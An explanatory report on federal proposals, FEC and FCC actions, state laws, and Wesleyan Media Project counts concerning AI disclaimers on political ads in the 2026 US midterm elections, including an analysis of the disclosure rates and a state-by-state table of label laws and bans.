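# AI disclaimers on political ads in the 2026 US midterms and the state laws on them

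## Who can require a political ad to say that it uses AI

Campaigns, parties and outside groups widely used generative AI, which produces images, video and voices from written instructions, in ads for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Voters in those elections chose the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state officials. Some of the ads carried a notice that AI had helped to make them, and others ran with no apparent notice. No single authority in the United States decides what a political ad must disclose, so there is no general answer to whether a missing notice broke the law.

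An AI ad is a political ad generated or altered, wholly or partly, with generative AI tools. This definition includes a lot of harmless material. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes an ad for Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for the House in Maryland, with a brief shot of AI-generated men in suits tossing golden basketballs at a carnival stall. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for realistic fabricated video, images or audio showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, but the footage of him reading them was fabricated.

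The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *AI in Political Attack Ads* notes that only a small label in one corner of that video, which read "AI Generated", showed that it was fabricated. An AI disclaimer is a notice of this kind, written or spoken inside the ad. It is easy to confuse with the much older sponsor disclaimer, the "paid for by" line. Suppose a group called Citizens for Better Roads posts a video in which a cloned voice has a mayor promising to double the fuel tax. The sponsor disclaimer, "Paid for by Citizens for Better Roads", can be accurate while viewers still believe that the mayor made the promise. The AI disclaimer would be a line such as "This audio was generated with AI", which doesn't identify who paid.

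Federal law requires broadcast stations to announce who paid for what they air, and candidates' ads to include a statement that the candidate approved them, as the Federal Communications Commission noted in the Federal Register (2024). There is no equivalent federal requirement to disclose the use of AI. Congress could create one, and a federal agency might be able to. States can pass their own laws, and the companies that carry ads can set conditions for their customers.

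### Congress

A federal statute would be the most direct way to require a disclaimer, since it could set one rule for every House, Senate and presidential race. Lawmakers have proposed one in each Congress since 2023, but none had become law by election day.

An early attempt was the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023). It would have amended the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main statute on money in federal campaigns, so that any political ad using generative AI for an image or video footage had to include a statement to that effect. Akin Gump's *Introduction of the REAL Political Ads Act* (2023) lists its leading sponsors, all Democrats: Representative Yvette Clarke and Senators Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Michael Bennet. The official title mentions images and video but not audio, which seems to leave out a cloned voice over ordinary footage. The Senate version went to the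 Rules Committee on the day of its introduction and got no further. (A similarly named bill from December 2025, the Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act, concerns content that federal agencies publish, according to Congressman Bill Foster's office.)

Klobuchar, who then chaired the Rules Committee, got further in 2024. On 15 May the committee approved three of her bills on AI and elections. One, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would have required disclosure. Another, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates and let those candidates have it taken down, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024). Senator Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected to both. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*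 links her concerns to a longer-running Republican complaint that government efforts against political disinformation violate speech rights and give regulators too much power. Klobuchar later planned to ask the full Senate to pass the two bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer urged colleagues to agree, according to the Congressional Record, but neither bill became law.

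The current Congress has introduced more bills but made less progress on them. Senators reintroduced the prohibition as the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) on 31 March 2025, and it did not advance beyond its referral to committee that day. Representative Joe Morelle and four other Democrats introduced the bill closest to a plain labelling rule, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, on 23 July 2026, a little over three months before the vote. It covers audio as well as images and video, and it applies to content "substantially generated" by AI, a phrase that would presumably exempt minor retouching. The bill went to the House Administration Committee, where Morelle was the senior member of the Democratic minority. He had told Axios, for *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026), that regulating campaign AI would "absolutely" be a priority, and House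 Democrats planned to push legislation in 2027 if they won the chamber.

Two other proposals from the summer of 2026 would have affected some of the same ads. The AI Labeling Act, introduced by a bipartisan group of senators, would require the companies that provide generative AI systems, rather than the advertisers who use them, to attach a visible label and a machine-readable one to what the systems produce (Music Business Worldwide, *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*, 2026). The FAIR Elections Act, from Senators Jeff Merkley and Alex Padilla, would ban false AI content meant to keep people from voting, such as wrong polling times. Padilla's office presents it as a protection for voters and election workers, and it would not require AI labels on political ads in general.

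### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the campaign finance statute and writes regulations under it. In July 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to use the statute's existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation".

That ban has two parts. The first bars a federal candidate, or anyone working for one, from pretending to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. The commission takes "damaging" to mean that the communication is intended to suppress votes for whoever is being impersonated. The second bars anyone from pretending to speak for a candidate or party to raise money.

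Public Citizen wanted a regulation applying the first half to deliberately false AI content about an opponent, unless the ad clearly and conspicuously disclosed that AI had generated the content and that it did not show real events. This exception would in effect have been an AI disclaimer rule, because a campaign that wanted to run a deepfake of its opponent could have avoided a violation by labelling it.

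The commission received more than 2,000 comments and rejected the petition on 19 September 2024. The American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* reports that commissioners voted 3 to 1 against writing a rule, with two abstentions, and then approved two explanatory documents by 5 to 1. The first, the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), explains that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers AI used to commit the fraud it describes, so the commission would take cases one at a time. The second, the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), repeats this as guidance and says it binds neither the commission nor the public.

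Under the FEC's guidance, the test is whether someone fraudulently poses as "acting for or on behalf of" another candidate, so a deceptive deepfake is not automatically illegal. If a candidate publishes a deepfake of her opponent confessing to a crime and names herself as the sponsor, she has not obviously claimed to be acting for him, and the guidance does not settle whether her ad would count. If an independent group runs the same video, the first half of the ban does not apply, since it covers only candidates, their agents and organizations under their control. The second half applies only if the group is impersonating someone to raise money. Even where the ban does apply, the offence is the impersonation, and federal law would not punish the lack of an AI disclaimer as such.

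The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced in July 2026, would widen the ban. According to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, it would explicitly name AI content, extend the prohibitions to anyone who purports to act for a candidate or committee, and drop the requirement that the matter be damaging. It too had not passed by Election Day.

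By then the FEC could not write a rule, because it needs four commissioners for most decisions and had two. Without a quorum, the commission cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, according to Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service, although the law stays in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The chair, Shana Broussard (2026), in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, urged the administration and the Senate to act on two pending nominees, but the commission still lacked a quorum in the autumn. In July two House members, the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, brought the commission a request concerning AI, as CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). A month after the election, Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as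 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reported that the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, and that complaints were accumulating and dozens were likely to be dismissed.

### The Federal Communications Commission

In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed the rule that would have come closest to a national AI disclaimer. The vote was 3–2 along party lines, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

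Under the plan published in the Federal Register, when a radio or television station agreed to air a political ad, it would ask the buyer whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would announce, just before or during the ad, that it contained information "generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". Television stations could have the notice read aloud or show it for at least four seconds, in letters at least four percent of the picture's height. Radio and television stations would also put a notice in their online political files, the public records of who buys political airtime, so that anyone could check which ads had used AI. Cable and satellite operators would have similar duties for programming they control.

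The FCC's proposal would have required a notice on a wide range of ads, though it banned nothing. It covered candidate and issue ads, state and federal races, and AI depictions of people or events whether or not they could fool anyone. Dunn's basketball players would have needed a notice, while even the most realistic online ads would not. S&P Global (2024) called the internet and social media the primary means of spreading AI-generated ads, and federal agencies could not regulate them. Even for broadcasting, the FCC was unsure whether it had the authority to adopt the rule, and it asked commenters.

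The FCC never adopted its proposed rule on AI in political ads. Brendan Carr, then the commission's senior Republican, opposed the plan and said in October 2024 that he did not expect a rule before that year's election (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*). Donald Trump won the election and made Carr chairman. In March 2026, the Nevada Broadcasters Association told its members that efforts at the FCC, the FEC and Congress had led to no national rules.

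Later developments point toward fewer rules. A December 2025 executive order directed the FCC chairman to wait for a Commerce Department report and then open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* notes that nearly two dozen state attorneys general wrote to the FCC to oppose the idea. The order concerns AI models rather than ads, but Radio Ink's *AI Executive Order May Have FCC and States on Collision Course* said it could change how stations handle political advertising. In October 2026, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

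### States, stations and platforms

That left the matter to the states. By June 2026, more than 30 had some law on AI media in political advertising, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common kind is a label law, which requires some AI political ads to carry an AI disclaimer. Other states ban certain deepfakes of candidates, and a few let people sue over any unauthorised imitation of their face or voice. It is uncertain how far states can apply these rules to federal races, because federal law sometimes overrides state law on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption.

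Federal law limits the freedom of television and radio stations to require a label. Section 315 of the Communications Act forbids broadcasters and local cable companies to edit a candidate's ad or reject it for its content, except in extreme circumstances, as Broadcast Law Blog explains. A station will therefore usually have to run a candidate's unlabelled deepfake, and most states with AI laws exempt stations in that position. Stations may reject ads from outside groups, however, and may face defamation suits over the ones they run.

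Online platforms have no equivalent duty to carry candidates' ads and can set their own terms. Google and Meta both require some political advertisers to disclose that they used digital creation tools, and both label the ads, according to *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Wiley's June 2026 alert still listed Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among the platforms with disclaimer or disclosure rules for political ads. An advertiser who ignores these company rules breaks the platform's terms, but breaks the law only if a state statute requires the same thing.

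CSMaP researchers had trouble finding AI ads in Google's and Meta's public archives of political ads when they tried to build a database of political AI content around the 2024 election. The platforms' label appeared in the archives as a small grey line reading "digitally created". The researchers exported the ads to search for the label by keyword, but it was missing from the descriptive data that came with each ad. The spreadsheet of Facebook political ads, for instance, had no column for AI. Research assistants therefore went through the archives ad by ad. The whole project found 71 examples, including submissions from consultants and the public. The researchers pointed out that a yes-or-no field for AI would have fixed the search problem, but it would still have missed ads whose advertisers used AI and did not declare it.

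### When a missing disclaimer is unlawful

Axios noted in May 2026 that an ad in a Kentucky House primary showed the candidate Ed Gallrein abandoning President Trump in a wartime foxhole, "without any apparent disclosure" of AI. Whether the sponsor had to disclose the use of AI depends on the state, the race, the date and the ad's content.

Whether a realistic deepfake of a candidate can lawfully run without an AI disclaimer depends partly on the state. In a state with no law on the subject, omitting the disclaimer is lawful. New Mexico and Mississippi have label laws, so the unlabeled video may be unlawful there. Minnesota forbids such portrayals without the candidate's consent, even if they are labeled. Some laws apply only during an election window, a set period before the vote, so a sponsor could post the video freely in spring but break the law by running it in October. If the candidate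 is running for Congress instead of the state legislature, the sponsor may argue that federal law displaces the state's rule. If the video is a joke, it may fall under the exemption for satire and parody that states generally provide.

Some ads can't be placed in any of these categories until an official or a judge decides. Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate in Oregon, depicted political rivals in a series of outlandish AI videos. Oregon requires political ads to disclose AI use, and in July 2026 the Secretary of State's Office was investigating whether one of the videos broke that rule, as VanderHart (2026) reported in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*.

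## The count of AI ads and how many were labelled

By mid-October 2026, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 AI ads from the midterm campaign, and 27 percent of them carried an AI disclaimer. The project is based at Wesleyan University and tracks political advertising under professors Erika Franklin Fowler, Michael Franz and Travis Ridout. The researchers describe their list as an undercount. How well the 27 percent represents all AI ads depends on how they compiled the list.

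### How the project finds AI ads

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) began its count in May 2026. Staff search for ads with an AI disclaimer and add those that news outlets or AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising, have reported as using AI. Coders, who watch ads and record what they contain, flag others that look AI-made, and the team confirms these before listing them.

The coders' role grew over the year. When the Wesleyan Media Project published its first count on 28 May, they had only just begun and had not caught up with the ads already running, so that list must have come mostly from disclaimers and press reports. The project was also watching mainly for deepfakes then. By 4 September, when it published *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), it was looking for other AI visuals as well. The coders' larger role affects any comparison between the two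 releases, because coders can find ads that have no disclaimer and no press coverage.

The list covers ads on broadcast television, connected television (streaming on a TV set) and digital platforms. The project's description does not mention radio, although AdImpact's data for the project's general spending tables include it. If the list omits radio, it misses a medium where a cloned voice would be especially hard to catch. The list also omits AI material that nobody paid to run as an ad. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points out that fans, rather than the campaign, made many of the widely shared AI videos featuring Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California.

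Each ad counts once, whether its sponsor spent a few thousand dollars on it or several million. The spending totals are the sum of AdImpact's estimates for each ad. They cover only what sponsors paid to show the ads, so they exclude any money that AI saved in production.

### The published totals

The project published three counts before the election, and a further spending total appeared in the press afterwards.

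| Published | AI ads | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Republican side | Democratic side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% of ads | 18% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending |
| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 27% | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads |
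| 12 November | not given | $187 million | not given | 90% of ads | not given |

AI ads were a small part of the campaign in spring. The $19.7 million in the May release was about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and governors' races by then. But the number of AI ads was rising quickly, and 20 of the 33 had first run since the beginning of April.

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published the October count in "GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows", a release mainly about another subject. Greenwood (2026) gives the fullest account of the release's AI figures in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and adds that the ads had run in 34 states. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the figures go up to 11 October.

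Both articles compare the $137 million with the 2024 election, for which the project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads. The new figure is more than 2,700 times as large. The 2024 figure is unreliable because the project did not start tracking AI ads regularly until 2026, and the New York University researchers' search of the platforms' archives showed that AI ads did exist in 2024. But missed ads can't explain much of the increase. Even if the project had missed 99 percent of the 2024 spending, the true total would have been under $5 million.

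Deck (2026) reports the post-election figure of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck does not name the researchers behind the number, but it seems to continue the Wesleyan series. Deck puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which is consistent with a 2024 figure of just under $50,000.

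The item's claim that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, up from 81 percent in October, looks wrong. The 90 percent is more likely their share of spending, which was already 88 percent in October. About 42 of the 220 ads in October came from other sponsors. For those 42 to make up only a tenth of the list, it would have had to grow to around 400 ads within a month, with every new ad coming from Republican-affiliated groups. Spending rose by only about a third in that time.

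Deck's item does not include a disclosure rate, and the project does not seem to have published a final one. On 24 November, three weeks after the vote, the newest release on the project's list was from 30 October and covered government ethics as a theme in ads. The 27 percent is therefore the latest disclosure rate available, but it does not cover the end of the campaign. About $50 million of the $187 million entered the total after the October count.

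### Labelled ads among the new additions

The fall from 48 to 27 percent understates how rare disclaimers were among the ads found later, because each release also includes all the ads from the one before. The number of newly added ads with disclaimers can be worked out by subtracting each release's count from the next. In May, 48 percent of 33 ads must be 16. In September, the project reported that 69 percent of 164 ads had no disclaimer, which must be 113, so 51 had one. In October, 27 percent of 220 ads is 59 or 60.

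| When the ads joined the list | Ads | With an AI disclaimer | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 28 May | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| Between the May and September releases | 131 | 35 | 27% |
| Between the September and October releases | 56 | 8 or 9 | about 15% |

The last row is uncertain because the subtraction assumes that every ad on the September list was still there in October with the same classification. If the project had dropped three labelled ads in the meantime, for example, the labelling rate among the additions would be nearer 20 percent.

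The disclosure rate may have fallen because of how coders found the ads, rather than because advertisers became less willing to label them as the election approached. The May list relied heavily on ads that carried an AI disclosure, so its rate would have been high whatever advertisers in general were doing. Once coders started to find unlabelled ads by eye, the rate would have fallen even if no advertiser had changed its behaviour. An ad added to the list in August may also have first run in April, when the coders were still catching up.

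That explanation fits the drop between May and September better than the later one, because the September release already describes the fuller method, although the coders may still have had a backlog. The drop after September is also surprising because some state laws apply only during an election window, so more ads should have needed a disclaimer in the autumn than in the summer. Perhaps more of the late ads ran in states that required nothing, or more sponsors ignored the rules, but it isn't possible to tell from 56 ads with no published breakdown.

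In September, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending. That averages roughly $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $345,000 per labelled ad. Ads with more spending usually reach more people, so the share of AI advertising that viewers saw with a disclaimer was probably closer to 22 percent than to 31. Neither Greenwood nor Rogelberg gives the equivalent figure for October.

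### Which ads the list picks up and which it misses

Searching for disclaimers pushes up the measured disclosure rate, because an unlabelled ad is counted only if somebody notices that it used AI. Fowler said of some ads on the list that without a disclaimer "it would be hard to know that AI was there". Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, adds that many of the ads were identifiable only because they ran in states that require some form of disclosure.

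The size of this effect depends on how many unlabelled ads the project missed, which nobody knows. If it found all 59 labelled ads but only half of the unlabelled ones, there would be 322 unlabelled ads instead of 161, and the true disclosure rate would be about 15 percent. If it found only a quarter of the unlabelled ads, the rate would be about 8 percent. The project surely missed some labelled ads too, since a disclaimer can be small and brief. But missed ads would make 27 percent too low only if the project missed a larger share of labelled ads than of unlabelled ones, which is hard to believe because it was looking for labels.

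Mundane uses of AI are the most likely to escape notice. Rogelberg mentions AI footage of a handshake used in place of a stock clip, and Greenwood lists voiceovers among the jobs that political professionals now give to AI tools. A viewer has little chance of spotting either. Franz acknowledged in May that the project could catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back, but missed "less obvious uses of AI". There may be many of these. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, the trade body for campaign professionals, 83 percent of respondents used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. That includes tasks such as data analysis and fundraising emails, so it can't be converted into a number of ads. But almost every AI ad that goes undetected lacks a disclaimer, so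 leaving these ads out of the count makes disclosure look more common than it was.

News coverage adds striking ads to the count, which could raise or lower the share that is labelled. Journalists have an extra reason to write about a deepfake when it has no label, which would add unlabelled ads to the count and lower the rate. But state laws are most likely to cover realistic fakes of politicians, so the sponsor of such an ad has more reason to label it than the sponsor of an ad with an AI-generated handshake. Nearly half of the ads in the October count showed AI versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story. The proportion is probably much smaller among all AI ads, including undetected ones.

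The coders and the team could make a smaller error in the opposite direction by mistaking conventional computer graphics for AI. They would then list the ad as an unlabelled AI ad, because its makers had nothing to disclose. The confirmation step should keep such cases rare.

Because of these biases, probably fewer than 27 percent of all AI ads in the media the project covers had a disclaimer. This conclusion doesn't extend to deepfakes of politicians alone, which are easier to spot and so are probably listed more completely. The project has not published a separate disclosure rate for them.

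### The parties

Republican candidates and allied groups sponsored most of the ads in every count, and their share of the spending grew. Between the September and October releases, their spending on AI ads rose from about $66 million to about $121 million, while spending by everyone else rose by roughly $3 million. They therefore accounted for about 95 percent of the increase. The sponsors outside both parties were independent candidates and groups running issue ads.

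Ridout told Fortune that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads, partly because President Trump and other party leaders have vocally supported building AI infrastructure. Raw Story quotes him arguing that Democrats run a "reputational risk" if they use a tool they say needs regulating. Talarico, the Democrat in the Texas Senate race, ran an ad with a title stating that humans, not AI, had made it.

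Some of the gap could come from how the project finds ads. If Democrats tended to use AI for backgrounds and voiceovers while Republicans used it for deepfakes of their opponents, the project would catch more of the Republican ads. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because more Republicans than Democrats in the consultants' survey said they used AI every day.

Republicans ran at least 118 of the 160 or so unlabelled ads in October, since at most 42 can have come from other sponsors. The totals don't show whether Republicans labelled a smaller share of their ads than other sponsors did. The Republican disclosure rate could have been anywhere from about 10 percent, if the other sponsors labelled all their ads, to about 34 percent, if they labelled none. The rate for the 26 or 27 Democratic ads could have been anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

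The project's May and September releases do not break disclosure down by party, state or type of race, and neither do Greenwood and Rogelberg's accounts of the October release. State figures would be the most useful for judging legality, since they would show whether labels were concentrated where the law required them.

### Why the disclosure rate is not a violation rate

The project recorded whether each ad had an AI disclaimer. It did not publish a comparison of each ad with the law that applied to it, so the 73 percent of ads without a disclaimer can't be read as the share that broke the law.

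The Wesleyan count would treat an unlabelled ad the same way whether or not its state requires disclosure. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that AI ads ran in Kansas's US Senate race and in a Missouri House race. Neither state requires disclosure, so an unlabelled ad there broke no state disclosure rule. New York does require it. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August over AI ads by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, and *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes one of his videos that never mentions its use of AI.

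The number of states doesn't help much either. Greenwood says 30 states require some kind of AI disclaimer. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) cites a June tally by the National Conference of State Legislatures that lists 28, plus three that prohibit certain deepfakes outright. The ads on the October list ran in 34 states. If 30 states had label laws, anywhere from 14 to 30 of those 34 could have had one. Even an exact number would be of little use without a count of the ads that ran in each state.

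Calculating a violation rate would require checking each of the roughly 160 unlabelled ads against the law. The project's directors have not presented the missing disclaimers as violations. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2026) appeared under a summary that attributed the lack of disclosure to "a patchwork of state legislation".

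The project counts an ad as labelled if it has a disclaimer disclosing the use of AI. Some statutes also set the disclaimer's wording or the size of its letters, so some of the 59 or 60 labelled ads may not have complied with the law in the states where they ran.

Even a complete check of the 220 ads would not show what share of the unlabelled AI ads across the whole campaign broke the law. Label laws helped the project find ads, so the list probably overrepresents states that have them. The ads it missed are likely to include a larger share that needed no disclaimer, either because their state had no rule or because they used AI for something as minor as a handshake.

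## Which states required a label and which did not

On election day, 27 states required an AI disclaimer on at least some political ads. Three others banned certain deepfakes, even labeled ones. Hawaii had passed a label law, but a court struck it down. The remaining 19 states had no law aimed at AI in election ads.

Most of this breakdown comes from two lists. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on 21 October 2026, records what happened to each state's bills on election deepfakes. In June, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, divided the states with laws into those that require labels and those with bans, according to the Kansas Press Association.

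| Position on 3 November 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Requires a label on some AI ads (27) | Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Michigan, Mississippi, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, North Dakota, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, Washington, Wisconsin |
| Bans some deepfakes, even labelled ones (3) | Maryland, Minnesota, Texas |
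| Passed a law that a court struck down (1) | Hawaii (courts also blocked two of California's laws, but not its label law) |
| Has no law on AI in election ads (19) | Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Kansas, Massachusetts, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia, Wyoming |

Some of the 27 label laws forbid deceptive deepfakes unless they carry a disclaimer, so an advertiser can still run one by labelling it. South Dakota's law is one of these, and NCSL does not count it among the outright bans, even though it is called "An Act to Prohibit the Use of a Deepfake to Influence an Election".

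California is one of a few states that are hard to classify. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) includes a map, based on NCSL's data, that shows California as a state whose law the courts struck down. Courts blocked two California laws from 2024, one on deceptive election content and one on the platforms that host it. But a third law from that year, AB 2355, requires political committees to label ads generated or substantially altered by AI. WashU Law's *Political Media* gives its effective date as 1 January 2025 and mentions no ruling against it, so California belongs with the states that required a label.

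Sources also disagree about Oregon's law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts Oregon in *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* as a fourth state that bans deepfakes even with a disclaimer. NCSL does not, and a memo for the Montana Legislature describes the law as a disclaimer requirement with civil penalties. Oregon's investigation into Lockwood's video was also about whether he had disclosed his use of AI.

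Tennessee is the least certain entry because Public Citizen records a March 2026 law there but does not describe its contents. NCSL counts 28 states that require a label, including California and Hawaii. The total comes to 28 if Tennessee is included and Pennsylvania, whose 2025 law covers digital forgery in general, is not.

The laws in the 27 listed states did not all cover every race. Louisiana's excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video about a candidate for Congress needed no label there.

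### Why the published totals differ

NCSL counted 31 states in June, 28 with label laws and three with bans. Curi and Deehan used the same data but excluded California and Hawaii because of court rulings, which left 29 states with laws in effect. Including California because of AB 2355 brings the total to 30.

Greenwood also counted 30 states in *Campaigns & Elections*, but he described them as requiring some sort of disclaimer and may have included the three states with bans. Higginbotham reported 27 states with disclosure rules and four with bans. Her 27 seems to match the table only by coincidence. She probably followed MultiState in treating Oregon as a ban, in which case she would have had to still count Hawaii as a label state to reach 27.

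The total can be higher if it includes general laws against impersonation. Wiley's count of more than 30, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, includes laws that let people sue over imitations. Virginia has such a law but none on AI in election ads. In 2025, New Jersey set criminal penalties for producing or spreading deepfakes. WashU Law lists that statute among political media laws, but Public Citizen leaves it out. Candidates might be able to use these laws against damaging deepfakes, but the laws do not require AI disclaimers.

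Other totals differ because they are older. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states on 9 January 2026, before five more passed laws that year. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* announced Maryland as the 30th in May, and Louisiana followed in June.

A count of enacted laws can also include some that have not yet taken effect or have expired. Nevada enacted its law in June 2025, but it did not take effect until 1 January 2026. California enacted a further bill, AB 502, in September 2026, but it probably did not apply to the midterms because California statutes normally take effect the following January. Massachusetts enacted a temporary measure in November 2024 that expired the following February.

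### How the laws spread

The bill numbers and dates below come from Public Citizen. The running total includes Hawaii and leaves out Pennsylvania's general forgery law and the expired Massachusetts measure.

| Year | States passing their first law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California (AB 730), Texas (SB 751) | 2 |
| 2023 | Michigan (HB 5144), Minnesota (HF 1370), Washington (SB 5152) | 5 |
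| 2024 | Alabama (HB 172), Arizona (SB 1359), Colorado (HB 1147), Delaware (HB 316), Florida (HB 919), Hawaii (SB 2687), Idaho (HB 664), Indiana (HB 1133), Mississippi (SB 2577), New Hampshire (HB 1596), New Mexico (HB 182), New York (state budget), Oregon (SB 1571), Utah (SB 131), Wisconsin (AB 664) | 20 |
| 2025 | Kentucky (SB 4), Montana (SB 25), Nevada (AB 73), North Dakota (HB 1167), Rhode Island (HB 5872), South Dakota (SB 164) | 26 |
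| 2026 | Louisiana (HB 459), Maine (LD 517), Maryland (SB 141), Tennessee (HB 1513), Vermont (S 23) | 31 |

Texas and California acted well before generative AI tools were in wide use, and no other state joined them for almost four years. Most of the states with laws passed them in 2024, when lawmakers feared that deepfakes would disrupt the presidential election. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) counts 16 states for that year instead of 15, presumably because California passed new laws then, but its total is also 20. Eighteen of those 20 states had chosen disclosure requirements, and Texas and Minnesota had chosen bans.

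The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, saw little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. Lawmakers in 25 states were still considering new proposals in 2025. By April, the number of states with laws had reached 23. Kuckuk (2025), presenting for NCSL to Vermont's legislature, called that pace fast and said research had not clearly shown that disclosure labels work.

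Legislatures were much more willing to act on sexual deepfakes than on political ones. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in 2025 up to 10 July, 42 dealt with sexually explicit material and eight with political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

Eleven states passed their first law after the 2024 election, so 2026 was their first federal general election with one.

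Party control predicts little about whether a state had passed a law. Republicans held the governorship and both chambers in 23 states in 2026 (counting Nebraska's officially nonpartisan legislature as Republican), and 13 of those states, or 57 percent, had passed one. Democrats had full control in 16 states, of which 11, or 69 percent, had passed one. Of the 11 states with divided government, seven had, or 64 percent. If two fewer Democratic states had passed laws, the Democratic rate would be no higher than the Republican one. Control in 2026 is also an imperfect measure, since Democrats had full control in Michigan and Minnesota when those states passed their laws in 2023 but no longer did in 2026.

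Public Citizen, which campaigns for these laws, says they have had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. But Republican governors vetoed bills in Louisiana in 2024 and Virginia in 2025. Louisiana enacted a law in 2026, when Jeff Landry, who had vetoed the 2024 bill, was still governor.

### Large and contested states without a label law

Three of the four most expensive Senate races were in states with no label law. Advertisers spent about $463 million on Senate races for the two parties' candidates in the two weeks to 11 October, according to figures from the Wesleyan Media Project. Just over half of that was spent in Ohio ($100 million), Texas ($96 million) and Iowa ($42 million). Michigan, the other state in the top four, had a label law in force and accounted for about $50 million. Georgia, North Carolina and Kansas also had competitive Senate races and no label law.

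Based on these sums, a large share of the season's advertising probably ran where no state law required an AI disclaimer. However, the sums cover all ads, and AI ads may have been distributed differently. Texas is a partial exception because its ban could still make some deepfakes unlawful.

Public Citizen's records show how close many of these states came to passing a law.

| State | Leading bill | What happened to it |
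|---|---|---|
| Georgia | SB 9 | Passed both chambers in March 2025 but failed in January 2026 |
| Illinois | HB 1832 | Absorbed four earlier deepfake bills in May 2026; no enactment on record by 21 October |
| Iowa | HF 2609 | Passed the House in March 2026, failed in April |
| Kansas | HB 2559 | Stalled in the House in 2024 |
| Massachusetts | H 5093 and H 5094 | Passed the House in February 2026, failed in July |
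| Missouri | SB 1012 | Passed the Senate in May 2026, failed the same month |
| New Jersey | A 2818 / S 2543 | Passed the Assembly in June 2024, failed in January 2026; newer bills pending |
| North Carolina | H 375 and H 934 | Failed in August 2026; in 2024 each chamber had passed a bill, but neither became law |
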